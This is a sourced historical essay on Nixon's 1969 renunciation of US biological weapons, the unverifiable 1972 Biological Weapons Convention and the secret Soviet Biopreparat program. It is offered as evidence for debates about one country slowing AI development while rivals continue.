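# The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Biopreparat program, and what they imply for slowing AI alone

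## What are biological weapons, and what did the two superpowers have by 1969?

A biological weapon is a living organism or virus, together with the means to deliver it, used to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed such weapons during the Cold War. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American program without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The Soviets then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it behind a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat.

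### Germs, toxins and chemicals

Before 1969, American officials tended to treat "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group insisted on separating the two in *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a top-secret report to the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Most chemical weapons, such as nerve gas, act fast enough to suit a battlefield, but an army needs large quantities of them. A biological agent has to incubate in its victims first, so it is little use to a commander who wants a result that day. But a small amount could infect people across hundreds of square miles, and nobody can be confident of keeping the effects inside the target area. Some diseases would spread well beyond the people who first caught them.

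Toxins fall between the two. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, define them as highly poisonous chemicals produced by bacteria and other organisms. Toxins are not alive, and they cannot multiply or spread from person to person. Military planners also sorted all these weapons by intended effect: lethal agents kill, incapacitating agents disable people temporarily, and anticrop agents destroy food supplies.

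An offensive program aims to produce usable weapons, while defensive work covers vaccines, detection and protection. The two are hard to separate in practice because researchers in both need the same dangerous organisms and much of the same knowledge, and a military that wants to protect its troops will want to know what an attack would do to them. Defense was also far from solved in 1969. The staff of the National Security Council rated biological defense easier than defense against nerve agents, because a gas mask protects soldiers well against germs, while nerve agents also require cumbersome clothing. But soldiers have to know when to put the mask on, and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that no country was known to have a working way of detecting a biological attack in time.

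The equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and military uses. A plant that grows microbes for vaccines has much of what a weapons plant needs. The 1969 report warned that a state with even a limited modern industrial base could adapt some of its chemical and pharmaceutical facilities to weapons work, that important parts of the technology were available in open sources, and that a small offensive capability need not be expensive. It also mentioned Sweden as a country that did high-quality research in the field with no sign of wanting weapons. An observer can tell what a missile silo is for by looking at it, but judging a fermentation plant requires finding out what the people inside intend to do with it.

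### What the Geneva Protocol banned

In 1969, the only international ban directly covering biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925 after the gas attacks of the First World War. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*, the American delegation went to Geneva seeking a ban on exporting gas for use in war. France suggested a wider agreement not to use poison gas at all, and Poland proposed adding "bacteriological methods of warfare."

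The ban covered only use in war. AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol*, an entry in a treaty database, makes explicit that states remained free to develop, produce and store the weapons. Several governments, including the British, French and Soviet, also declared that the Protocol would stop binding them if an enemy or an enemy's ally broke it. NTI, an American arms control organization, concludes that such reservations turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. A government could therefore build an arsenal and hold it for retaliation while complying fully. The Protocol also had no procedure for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined in April 1928, the same year it ordered its own biological weapons program.

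The United States had pushed for the Protocol but had not ratified it. The Senate received the treaty in 1926 and never voted on it. *Message From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* (Rogers, 1970) recounts that it went back to the president in 1947. The failure to ratify became an embarrassment. During the Korean War the communist side accused the United States of germ warfare but refused an international investigation, and in 1952 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to call on every member to ratify. The United States answered that it would not renounce any weapon of mass destruction without a disarmament agreement that had effective safeguards. The resolution failed, with ten of the Council's eleven members abstaining. It would not have restricted the Soviet program anyway, because the Protocol allowed countries to possess biological weapons. The use of tear gas and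 herbicides in Vietnam brought fresh criticism in the 1960s, but the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

### The American program

The US Army set up its offensive program in 1943 at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to the Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015), the program was meant from the start to develop both defenses and weapons for retaliating in kind against a biological attack. By the 1960s, Fort Detrick did the research and development, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was an open-air test site, and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced the agents and filled the munitions.

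According to Tucker and Mahan, after a quarter of a century of work the program had two lethal agents for use against people (the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia), three incapacitating ones, two fungi that attack wheat and rice, and two toxins. All of these lose potency in storage, so the Army had to replace its stocks every year.

The United States also ran large trials. Under a program called Project 112, the Deseret Test Center in Utah planned 134 chemical and biological tests between 1962 and 1973 and carried out 50 of them. The sea trials, in the Pacific and the North Atlantic, tested how vulnerable warships were to attack. The land trials, in several American states, Panama, Canada and Britain, examined how agents behaved in different climates and settings. The Military Health System's *Project 112 SHAD* reports that 6,400 service members have been identified as participants,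 and that some people near the land trials may have been unknowingly exposed to simulants, the supposedly harmless substitutes for real agents. Defense Department investigators found no record of illness or death from these exposures at the time. But they were searching forty-year-old files scattered among several services, so the absence of a record is fairly weak evidence.

Other experiments took place in the United States. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin on mock attacks with simulants in the New York subway and at Washington's National Airport. She also describes how the Army exposed vaccinated volunteers, who were Seventh-day Adventist soldiers, to Q fever in the Utah desert.

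For all this activity the program was cheap, and its stock of finished weapons was small. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group gave these figures for 1969:

| | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $36.4 million | $172 million (proposed for fiscal 1970) |
| Stockpile | No large inventory of dry agents for use against people | About 30,000 tons of agent |
| Means of delivery | Eight aircraft spray devices; no missiles; small quantities in "special warfare devices" | Artillery shells, aircraft spray tanks and other munitions |

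Research, development and testing took $29.4 million of the biological total. Keeping the pilot production plant running cost another $5.5 million, and refilling the stockpiles only $1.5 million. Research spending had peaked at $39 million in fiscal 1964 and had been falling since. The Army had designed a biological missile warhead but had never produced it in quantity.

The phrase "no large inventory" applied only to dry agents for use against people. The National Security Council staff noted that replenishing the wheat fungus alone took 16 tons a year, and Wampler also reports more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of a lethal toxin. Still, what the United States had in 1969 was mostly knowledge of the agents it had studied and the devices it had tested, along with a plant that could make more agents.

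The United States had not settled what its biological weapons were for. In principle, the lethal agents were meant to deter or answer a biological attack. The government had renounced using them first, but it kept the option of using incapacitating or anticrop agents first if the president approved. The council's staff wrote in October 1969 that the country had no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on the subject.

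### The first Soviet program

The Soviet program is much harder to document. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the official papers on the offensive program remain classified. Most of the available information comes from scientists who worked for Biopreparat in later years, and even its managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. German interrogations of Soviet prisoners provide some information about the early decades, but some of it turned out to be wrong.

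The outline still seems reliable. Disease killed or disabled more Russian soldiers than weapons did in every major war between 1904 and 1921. Typhus alone infected 20 to 30 million people in Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922. Yakov Fishman, who ran the Red Army's chemical warfare agency, set up a small laboratory in Moscow and in 1928 reported to his superiors that biological warfare was feasible. That year the Revolutionary Military Council issued a secret decree ordering an offensive and a defensive program.

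In 1937 a scientist who had unknowingly caught plague in the laboratory traveled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island. Stalin purged Fishman and many microbiologists, some of whom continued their research as prisoners. During the Second World War, the emphasis seems to have shifted to vaccines, which the same military institutes developed alongside weapons.

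The Soviet offensive program revived after 1945. Soviet troops invading Manchuria overran the headquarters of Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit, and captured some of its staff. Interrogators learned that Japanese teams had contaminated water sources along the Soviet border in the late 1930s. (The American report of 1969 nevertheless said that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological agents in modern times.) Moscow also learned of the joint American, British and Canadian effort. The military expanded its research, opened new institutes at Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and resumed open-air testing on an island in the Aral Sea. This first program eventually turned nine agents into weapons, including plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and were not in the American arsenal.

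By the late 1960s, though, the program was stagnating. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later claimed it was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas says the reasons are unknown but suggests two probable ones. One is competition from nuclear weapons. Most senior officers had come to think nuclear weapons were far superior to biological ones, and the few people who ran the biological program had little say over funding.

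The other, which he thinks may matter more, is Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who won Stalin's favor in the 1930s with doctored data and a promise of vastly larger harvests. Lysenko rejected modern genetics, and the state banned its teaching. He kept his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964. His followers stayed in senior posts after that, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

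Lysenko's influence cannot be the whole explanation, because the program developed much of its arsenal while he was at his most powerful. It used diseases found in nature and older laboratory methods, which did not depend on the new genetics. His doctrine better explains why Soviet scientists had so little to offer next. The leadership had not lost interest altogether, either. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found an archive index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed what Moscow took to be a large and successful American program and called for matching preparations. He could not obtain the decree itself.

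American officials knew almost none of this. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group admitted that its intelligence was much less firm on Soviet biological weapons than on chemical ones. The agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to develop an offensive capability, but they did not know whether it had one.

### Deterrence, détente and the question for AI

Nuclear weapons dominated the relationship between the two countries. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply so destructive that no gain could be worth it. The United States had once held a commanding military lead, but by the time Nixon took office it had "significant vulnerabilities", according to a volume of the U.S. Department of State's documentary history. Each side could now devastate the other, so both had reason to seek agreements. The easing of tension that followed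 is known as détente, and its best-known product was the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in May 1972. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume E–2* places the review of biological weapons among a series of arms control initiatives from the same years.

People now cite the episode as a precedent in arguments about artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run them. An AI slowdown is a deliberate delay in, or limit on, developing more capable models, whether by one company, one country or several countries. A common objection to slowing down alone is that rivals will carry on. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons on its own, while its main rival kept the means and, as it turned out,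 the will to make them. The case therefore offers some evidence about what happens when one side stops and its rival does not.

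## Why did Nixon give up biological weapons, and why did the treaty have no inspections?

The American decision grew out of a scandal over chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after the Army sprayed the nerve agent VX from a jet at nearby Dugway Proving Ground. NBC broadcast the story nationally in a February 1969 documentary, and Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, began asking the Pentagon what else it was testing. That spring the Army's plan to move old gas munitions across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic caused another outcry. In July nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa. Meanwhile, American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

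None of this involved germs, but officials, reporters and protesters spoke of "chemical and biological warfare", or CBW, so the biological program was blamed too.

### The review

The request for a review came from Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, whose department owned the weapons. On April 30, 1969, he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, asking for an immediate study of both programs. Laird had spent sixteen years in Congress and expected criticism, which Wampler notes was the reason he gave. Kissinger agreed on May 9. On May 28 he issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which ordered the agencies to examine the threat, the military usefulness of the weapons, the aims of research, and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

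According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the surviving documents with summaries, the Defense Department was late with its contribution and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October 5. Laird wanted the draft to include the views of every interested part of his department, and to see the papers himself. Meanwhile Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington still had no position. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons that summer, and the Soviet Union had proposed banning chemical and biological weapons together.

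On October 30, a group of senior officials who vetted papers for the National Security Council sent the draft back. Minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019) record that the group wanted its eleven issues sorted into three categories: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol. The officials also asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research.

### The scientists and the Joint Chiefs

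By then the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists who advised the White House, had finished its own study. It recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the existing stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent Kissinger these findings on October 22 and endorsed them. He also urged the White House to publicize the decision widely, because earlier inconsistency had left what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity."

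Kissinger was getting similar advice privately from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had worked on the subject since 1963, when he spent a summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick. Meselson came away thinking that the United States should avoid germ weapons because they were cheap. A country with a large nuclear arsenal would gain little from a cheaper weapon of mass destruction, but a poor country might gain a great deal. If the Americans spent years proving that such weapons worked, others could copy them.

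Meselson had helped gather the signatures of more than 5,000 scientists on a petition about these weapons, and he knew Kissinger well from Harvard. According to the Nixon Foundation's admiring account, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), the two ran into each other at an airport after Nixon had asked Kissinger to look into the matter. Meselson then wrote several papers for Kissinger arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists these papers among his unpublished work.

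The importance of this connection is easy to overstate. Laird had asked for the review on his own initiative, and the science committee's panel and most of the agencies reached the same conclusion as Meselson. Meselson's advantage was that he could make his case directly to the official who would write the president's options. The White House also did not do everything the scientists wanted. A letter to Kissinger of August 25, 1969, published by the Meselson Archive (1969), describes a meeting whose participants wanted a very comprehensive study and a debate before the administration announced a position. Kissinger's staff produced the study, but the debate took place in classified papers and closed meetings.

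The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the final interagency paper of November 10, which set out the arguments on each side. In favor of a lethal capability, the drafters listed three points:

- It might help deter others from using such weapons.
- Without a production line and delivery systems, the United States could not rebuild the capability in the time that a warning was likely to give it.
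- It cost very little to keep as a hedge against surprises.

The arguments they listed against keeping lethal germs were that nobody could be certain what area an attack would affect, that the United States did not seem to need the germs to deter a strategic attack with them, and that keeping them limited its freedom to support arms control.

The case for incapacitating agents was more specific. Commanders might use them before an amphibious landing, or to take a target with fewer deaths than conventional weapons would cause. But the agents made sense mainly as a first strike against an unprotected enemy, and most nations, including most American allies, would consider such a strike illegal. The enemy might also see no difference between a disease meant to disable and one meant to kill.

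Kissinger reduced all this to four options for the president:

1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons.
2. Keep only the incapacitating ones.
3. Keep only a research program, covering both offense and defense.
4. Keep only research for defense and for protection against technological surprise, meaning an unexpected advance by an enemy.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the fourth option, and Kissinger recommended it.

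The chemical half of the interagency paper warned that giving up lethal chemicals unilaterally would remove "a major bargaining lever" for obtaining sound arms control agreements. The biological half could have made the same argument but did not, evidently because the biological arsenal was not considered worth much as something to trade.

### The meeting of November 18

Nixon opened the National Security Council meeting by calling this a difficult and unpleasant subject about which "we have little real knowledge." In his prepared briefing, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, first admitted that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was limited. Nixon said he hoped the government knew more about its own weapons than about the Soviet Union's.

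General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the program. He said that its main value was deterrence, that it was the only one in the free world, and that agents and delivery systems cost just $7 million a year. The plant at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two to three years. Wheeler also said it was hard to verify what an enemy had.

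DuBridge answered that retaliating with germs made little military sense. The effects of an attack might not appear for two weeks, and a retaliatory germ attack would take another two weeks to work. Nobody knew how the disease would spread in the meantime. Kissinger also dismissed the incapacitating agents, remarking that those in stock would kill anybody who did not have two nurses.

Wheeler told the meeting that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they would like a minimal research program aimed at defense. This was close to the option they had formally opposed.

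Laird's concern was to save chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and he thought critics habitually attacked them together with biological ones. "We are on the verge of losing our CW [chemical warfare] capability," he said. He thought biological weapons had no deterrent value, and he had told Kissinger the evening before that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. His solution was to renounce biological weapons, defend chemical ones, and stop using a term that covered both.

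Nixon spoke mostly about presentation. He suggested moving some of the research to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, where the government could still get all the information it needed. "That relaxes the scientists," he said. He wanted a positive public statement that would show leadership and a concern for national security. He also expected the congressional armed services committees to oppose him.

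The minutes are condensed notes and may omit things, but they contain no prediction that the Soviet Union would follow the American example and no suggestion that Washington should ask Moscow for something first. Most of the discussion concerned chemical weapons, tear gas and how to explain the policy. Officials were deciding whether they wanted biological weapons at all, and almost all had concluded that they did not.

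### What Nixon announced, and what he kept

On November 25, 1969, Nixon briefed members of Congress at the White House and then spoke to the press. He renounced lethal biological weapons and "all other methods of biological warfare", confined American work to defensive research, and asked the Defense Department for recommendations on disposing of the stocks. He endorsed the principles of the British draft treaty and promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He kept the chemical arsenal but pledged that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first.

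Nixon said he was renouncing biological weapons because they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also said he hoped the American example would contribute to peace. He told the public that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to an enemy that failed to observe "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs. He hoped a rival would respond with similar restraint, but he had not made the policy depend on it.

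The secret order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35; Office of the Historian, 1969), includes a qualification that Nixon left out of his public statement. Confining the program to defense did "not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that scientists needed to understand to design defenses. This was reasonable because offensive and defensive research overlap so much. But it also meant that an outsider could not have confirmed the American renunciation just by checking that dangerous experiments had stopped.

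The announcement did not settle the status of toxins, which officials could plausibly classify as either chemical or biological. Within weeks *The New York Times* reported that agencies disagreed about the classification. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff recommended treating toxins as chemicals, which would have allowed the Army to keep them, and DuBridge agreed. On December 31 Kissinger ordered another study.

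The United States did not yet know how to make its toxins by chemical synthesis. It had to grow bacteria and extract the poison, so a toxin plant would have looked much like a germ weapons plant and would have made the November promise hard to believe. When the reviewing officials met in January 1970, Kissinger asked them to define a toxin and to draft a public justification for each option. The Defense Department's civilian leaders favored research into synthetic toxins, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to reserve the right to stockpile toxins made by either method. Nixon rejected both positions. On February 20, 1970, in National Security Decision Memorandum 44, he gave up the production, stockpiling and use of toxin weapons, however they were made, and again kept only defensive research.

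### Destroying the stocks

Laird sent Nixon his plans on July 6, 1970. The Defense Department would destroy all its biological agents, toxins and associated weapons, and cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million. It would give the health department the Army laboratories at Fort Detrick and the plant at Pine Bluff. DuBridge had already advised the White House to publicize the destruction so that the world would believe the policy was real.

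The United States began destroying its stocks at Pine Bluff in May 1971 and finished with the anticrop agents in early 1973. Fort Detrick became a center for cancer research. The Army kept a smaller defensive program. The government's first annual review, in February 1971, found that only the details of the program's warning systems might need to be secret, because they could help an enemy evade detection.

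However, the same review described American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs as inadequate and recommended giving it more attention. Fifteen months earlier, Nixon had told the public that careful monitoring would protect the country from cheating.

Not every part of the government obeyed the order. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small collection of agents and toxins. Wampler lists 100 grams of anthrax along with smallpox, the bacteria that cause botulism and several other organisms. The agency had worked with Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970, partly to develop poisons for assassinating foreign leaders. The collection did not amount to a surviving weapons program, because the production plant and the filled munitions were gone. But its discovery must have strengthened the doubts of Soviet officials who already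 thought the renunciation was a trick.

### Which reasons mattered

The simplest explanation for the decision is that biological weapons had little military value to a country with nuclear weapons. Both the options paper and the discussion on November 18 support this. The United States could deter a biological attack without biological weapons of its own, by threatening a massive conventional or nuclear reply. Biological weapons also took days or weeks to work, which made them useless on most battlefields. Even Wheeler, who defended them, put more effort into defending chemical weapons.

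But there was evidence that the weapons worked. The interagency paper listed the uncertain area of effect as a reason to give them up, but a footnote added that test results so far suggested the agents could be controlled, except in a strategic attack. In a 1965 Pacific trial, aircraft sprayed live tularemia and Q fever agents near Johnston Atoll, upwind of vessels carrying monkeys, and many of the monkeys became infected. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of Ed Regis's history of the program, concludes that Nixon ended it just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years.

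Nixon's public reason therefore fits the American arsenal rather badly. Anthrax and tularemia, its two lethal agents for use against people, do not ordinarily spread from person to person, so neither was likely to start a global epidemic. The effects of a large attack on a city were uncertain, since no trial could reproduce one, but the Army had shown that it could infect animals over a wide area of sea. However, it lacked a task for which the president would choose a biological weapon over his other weapons.

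Fear that cheap weapons would spread is harder to find in the official record. It was central to Meselson's thinking, and the interagency paper described how a state with modest industry could build a small arsenal. But the paper's list of arguments against keeping a lethal biological capability does not mention the risk of spread. That fear may have influenced some of the people involved, including Kissinger, but the documents offer much better support for the argument that the weapons had little military value.

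Public criticism clearly explains the timing of Nixon's decision. Laird cited it when he asked for the review, and in November 1969 Congress passed new restrictions on testing and transporting chemical and biological weapons. Criticism explains the content of the decision less well. The sheep deaths, the rail shipments, the Okinawa leak and the Vietnam controversy all involved chemicals, yet Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, the tear gas and the herbicides. If the government had only been trying to satisfy its critics, it would have given up some of those instead.

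Laird's argument fills that gap. The Pentagon hoped to protect its chemical weapons program by giving up the biological one, which nobody badly wanted. NSDM 35 began by abolishing the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, and in December Laird wrote to other officials asking that the government stop using it. Mauroni thinks it was right to separate the two kinds of weapon, but that Congress and others never accepted the distinction and efforts to modernize chemical weapons suffered as a result.

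Nixon also enjoyed the credit. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this, and said it would give the liberals among them something to think about. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, though, which suggests that they welcomed the political success but did not consider the issue very important.

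The United States gave up working biological weapons, and it did so without conditions. But its own officials thought it was not giving up much, and the evidence suggests that keeping the weapons had become embarrassing.

### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain had put forward its draft treaty on July 10, 1969 at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and revised it in August. It wanted to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Many armies held chemical weapons and would not give them up without reliable inspections, but a ban on biological weapons might be possible sooner.

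The Soviet Union objected because it wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. It argued that banning only biological weapons would weaken the Geneva Protocol and make chemical weapons look acceptable. This position also served Soviet propaganda by keeping attention on American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Washington sided with the British after November 1969, and in 1970 it persuaded them to add toxins. The talks stayed stalled until March 30, 1971, when the Soviet delegation unexpectedly submitted its own draft, which covered only biological weapons and toxins.

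William Rogers, the secretary of state, wrote to Nixon about the new draft on April 23. Nixon approved "moving ahead promptly", wanted regular reports, and would have to approve any change in the American position, according to the reply Kissinger attached in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The United States and the Soviet Union then worked out a common text, which each submitted to the conference on August 5, 1971.

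Several parts of the British proposal did not survive:

| | British draft, August 1969 | Treaty signed in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned outright | No separate ban; the treaty reaffirms the Geneva Protocol |
| Research aimed at producing weapons | Banned | Not mentioned, though "developing" weapons is banned |
| Toxins | Not covered | Covered |
| Complaint that someone has used the weapons | The UN secretary-general investigates | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
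| Complaint that someone is making them | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |

The British draft never provided for routine inspections. Kissinger told Nixon in November 1969 that it had "no on-site verification" and relied on UN bodies to investigate complaints. The draft would have given the secretary-general a standing role in cases of alleged use, so that an investigation could start without a vote by the great powers. The Soviet-American text removed that role. But even under the British draft, a complaint about a secret factory would have gone to the Security Council.

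In Article I, the central provision of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

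The ban on agents therefore depends on purpose. A country may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow it by the ton to fill bombs. This wording has the advantage of covering diseases nobody has discovered or engineered yet. But the treaty sets no limits on quantity and does not require members to declare their laboratories, so a government accused of cheating can answer that its work is defensive. To judge that answer, an inspector would need to know what the plant makes, how much, and why.

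The treaty provides no inspectors. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about problems. Under Article VI, a member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council and should include whatever evidence it has. If the Council starts an investigation, all members must cooperate. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the Soviet Union was one of them. The procedure therefore worked least well against the countries most able to build a large secret program. In later decades, governments tried and failed to add inspections.

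### Why Washington accepted it

In 1969 American officials did not intend to accept a treaty without inspections. Kissinger wrote that no one thought the United States should agree to the British draft as it stood. He recommended supporting it only in principle, and only if verification could be satisfactorily resolved. Some officials feared that even this would weaken American opposition to unverifiable clauses in other agreements. Nixon publicly promised to seek "necessary safeguards." Less than two years later, his negotiators accepted a complaint procedure that the Soviet Union could block.

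Once the United States had decided to destroy its biological weapons, even an unverifiable treaty could look better than none, because it required the country to give up nothing more. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union was free to build as many biological weapons as it liked. Signing one would at least commit Moscow to a legal promise, and breaking that promise might damage it politically if the breach came to light.

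Inspections would also have been very hard to get. Philip Farley, the deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the November meeting that it was "difficult to devise an inspection scheme." Because so much of the equipment was dual-use, ruling out weapons work would have required intrusive visits to vaccine makers, drug companies and military institutes in both the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviets had refused on-site inspection in other arms control talks for years, so insisting on it in 1971 would probably have meant no treaty.

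The Joint Chiefs had drawn the opposite lesson. Wheeler argued in 1969 that if the United States could not tell what an enemy was making, it should keep biological weapons of its own. He was right that the government would be unable to tell, but his colleagues disagreed about whether that mattered, given the US nuclear arsenal.

Nixon had little respect for the treaty. On the White House tapes he dismissed it as silly and meaningless around the time he was praising it in public. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents gives a milder account, in which Nixon and Kissinger mostly went along with arms control proposals on which the civilian and military agencies agreed, with "occasional grumbling" on the tapes. It also describes these negotiations as "fundamentally U.S.-Soviet dialogues," although they formally involved many countries.

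In 1972, the White House was interested mainly in its relationship with Moscow. Negotiations to limit nuclear missiles were nearing their end, and Nixon was due to visit Moscow in May. After the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none on December 16, 1971, Rogers had urged the president, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, to begin planning a signing ceremony. In a telephone transcript published by the U.S. Department of State, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pressed Kissinger to say whether Nixon would attend.

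Nixon attended the treaty's signing on April 10, 1972. According to a log from the University of Virginia's Miller Center, he and Kissinger talked that day about Soviet ships supplying North Vietnam, a possible blockade and the laying of mines. When they discussed the ceremony, they talked about Nixon's remarks on relations with the Soviet Union and about Dobrynin. The log shows how closely the signing was tied to Vietnam and Soviet diplomacy, but it lists only topics, so it doesn't show what either man thought of the treaty.

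France was the only country to abstain when the General Assembly voted on the treaty, and its representative objected that the treaty lacked effective international controls. France instead banned biological weapons through its own law in June 1972. China called the treaty a sham, mainly because it left out chemical weapons.

### When the ban became binding

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on April 10, 1972, but it did not yet bind them. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August. The Foreign Relations Committee delayed it because senators were still arguing with the administration about whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The Senate approved both the treaty and the Protocol in December 1974, after Nixon had resigned, and the treaty entered into force on March 26, 1975.

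For almost three years, the Soviet Union was a signatory to the ban but not fully bound by it. Under a widely accepted rule of treaty law, a country that has signed an agreement should not act to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, so expanding a weapons program in that period was already bad faith. From March 26, 1975, developing or producing the weapons was a direct violation. Article II gave each member until late December 1975, nine months later, to destroy any remaining stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

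## What did the Soviet Union build behind Biopreparat?

By the time the treaty took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union had set up the organization that would violate it. The American program had belonged to the Army and operated mainly at three known sites, while the Soviet program involved several ministries, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB. Its largest part, Biopreparat, was nominally part of the industry that made the country's vaccines and antibiotics.

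### When Biopreparat began

Published accounts date Biopreparat's founding anywhere from 1971 to 1974, apparently because the government created it in stages:

- In 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a secret joint decree that started a new weapons program based on genetic engineering. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, puts the approval at the very end of the year.
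- In 1972 the Council of Ministers created a secret interagency council of scientists and officials to advise on the work and supervise it.
- In 1973 another joint decree established Biopreparat, according to Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025).
- In April 1974 the agency in charge of the microbiological industry issued the order that turned Biopreparat into a working body. In June it transferred several existing plants to the new organization.

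*Biopreparat* (Chas Bartolome, 2022) dates Biopreparat's founding to 1971, while *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) dates it to 1973. Both dates can be defended, since Zilinskas reports that the 1971 decree already ordered Biopreparat's creation. But the decrees are still secret, and the head of one Academy institute has listed the governing ones as those of 1973, 1981 and 1985, omitting 1971.

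The government also issued an edict in 1974 promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The policy was genuine and gave officials a truthful reason for building new laboratories.

Some of the plants that Biopreparat took over were much older than the treaty. Construction at Berdsk, in Siberia, began in 1957, and the government ordered another plant at Omutninsk in 1958. Both made civilian products but could switch to producing biological agents in wartime. The Soviet Union was therefore already hiding weapons capacity in civilian factories before the treaty, and after 1972 it used the same method for research on a far larger scale.

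### Who gave the orders

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was at the top of the program's chain of command. The party's general secretary received briefings and authorized the main directives, and one Politburo member was responsible for all military industry. Official papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems."

Below the Politburo, the Military-Industrial Commission coordinated weapons production across the economy and had a directorate just for biological weapons. It gave Biopreparat its five-year plans, the last of which contained nearly 300 projects.

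The 15th Directorate of the Defense Ministry set the military's requirements. It supervised Biopreparat's work, supplied most of its staff and kept control of the weapons stockpiles. People at Biopreparat called the Defense Ministry "the Customer." General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had been Stalin's health minister, directed the military's biological work from 1954 until he retired in 1985.

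The interagency council connected the military with the scientists. According to Alibek and Handelman, a government minister chaired it, and its members included representatives of the Central Committee, the 15th Directorate and Biopreparat, along with institute directors and senior officials from the Academy of Sciences and the health ministry. Smithson places the council under the Academy, while Zilinskas places it under the microbiological industry.

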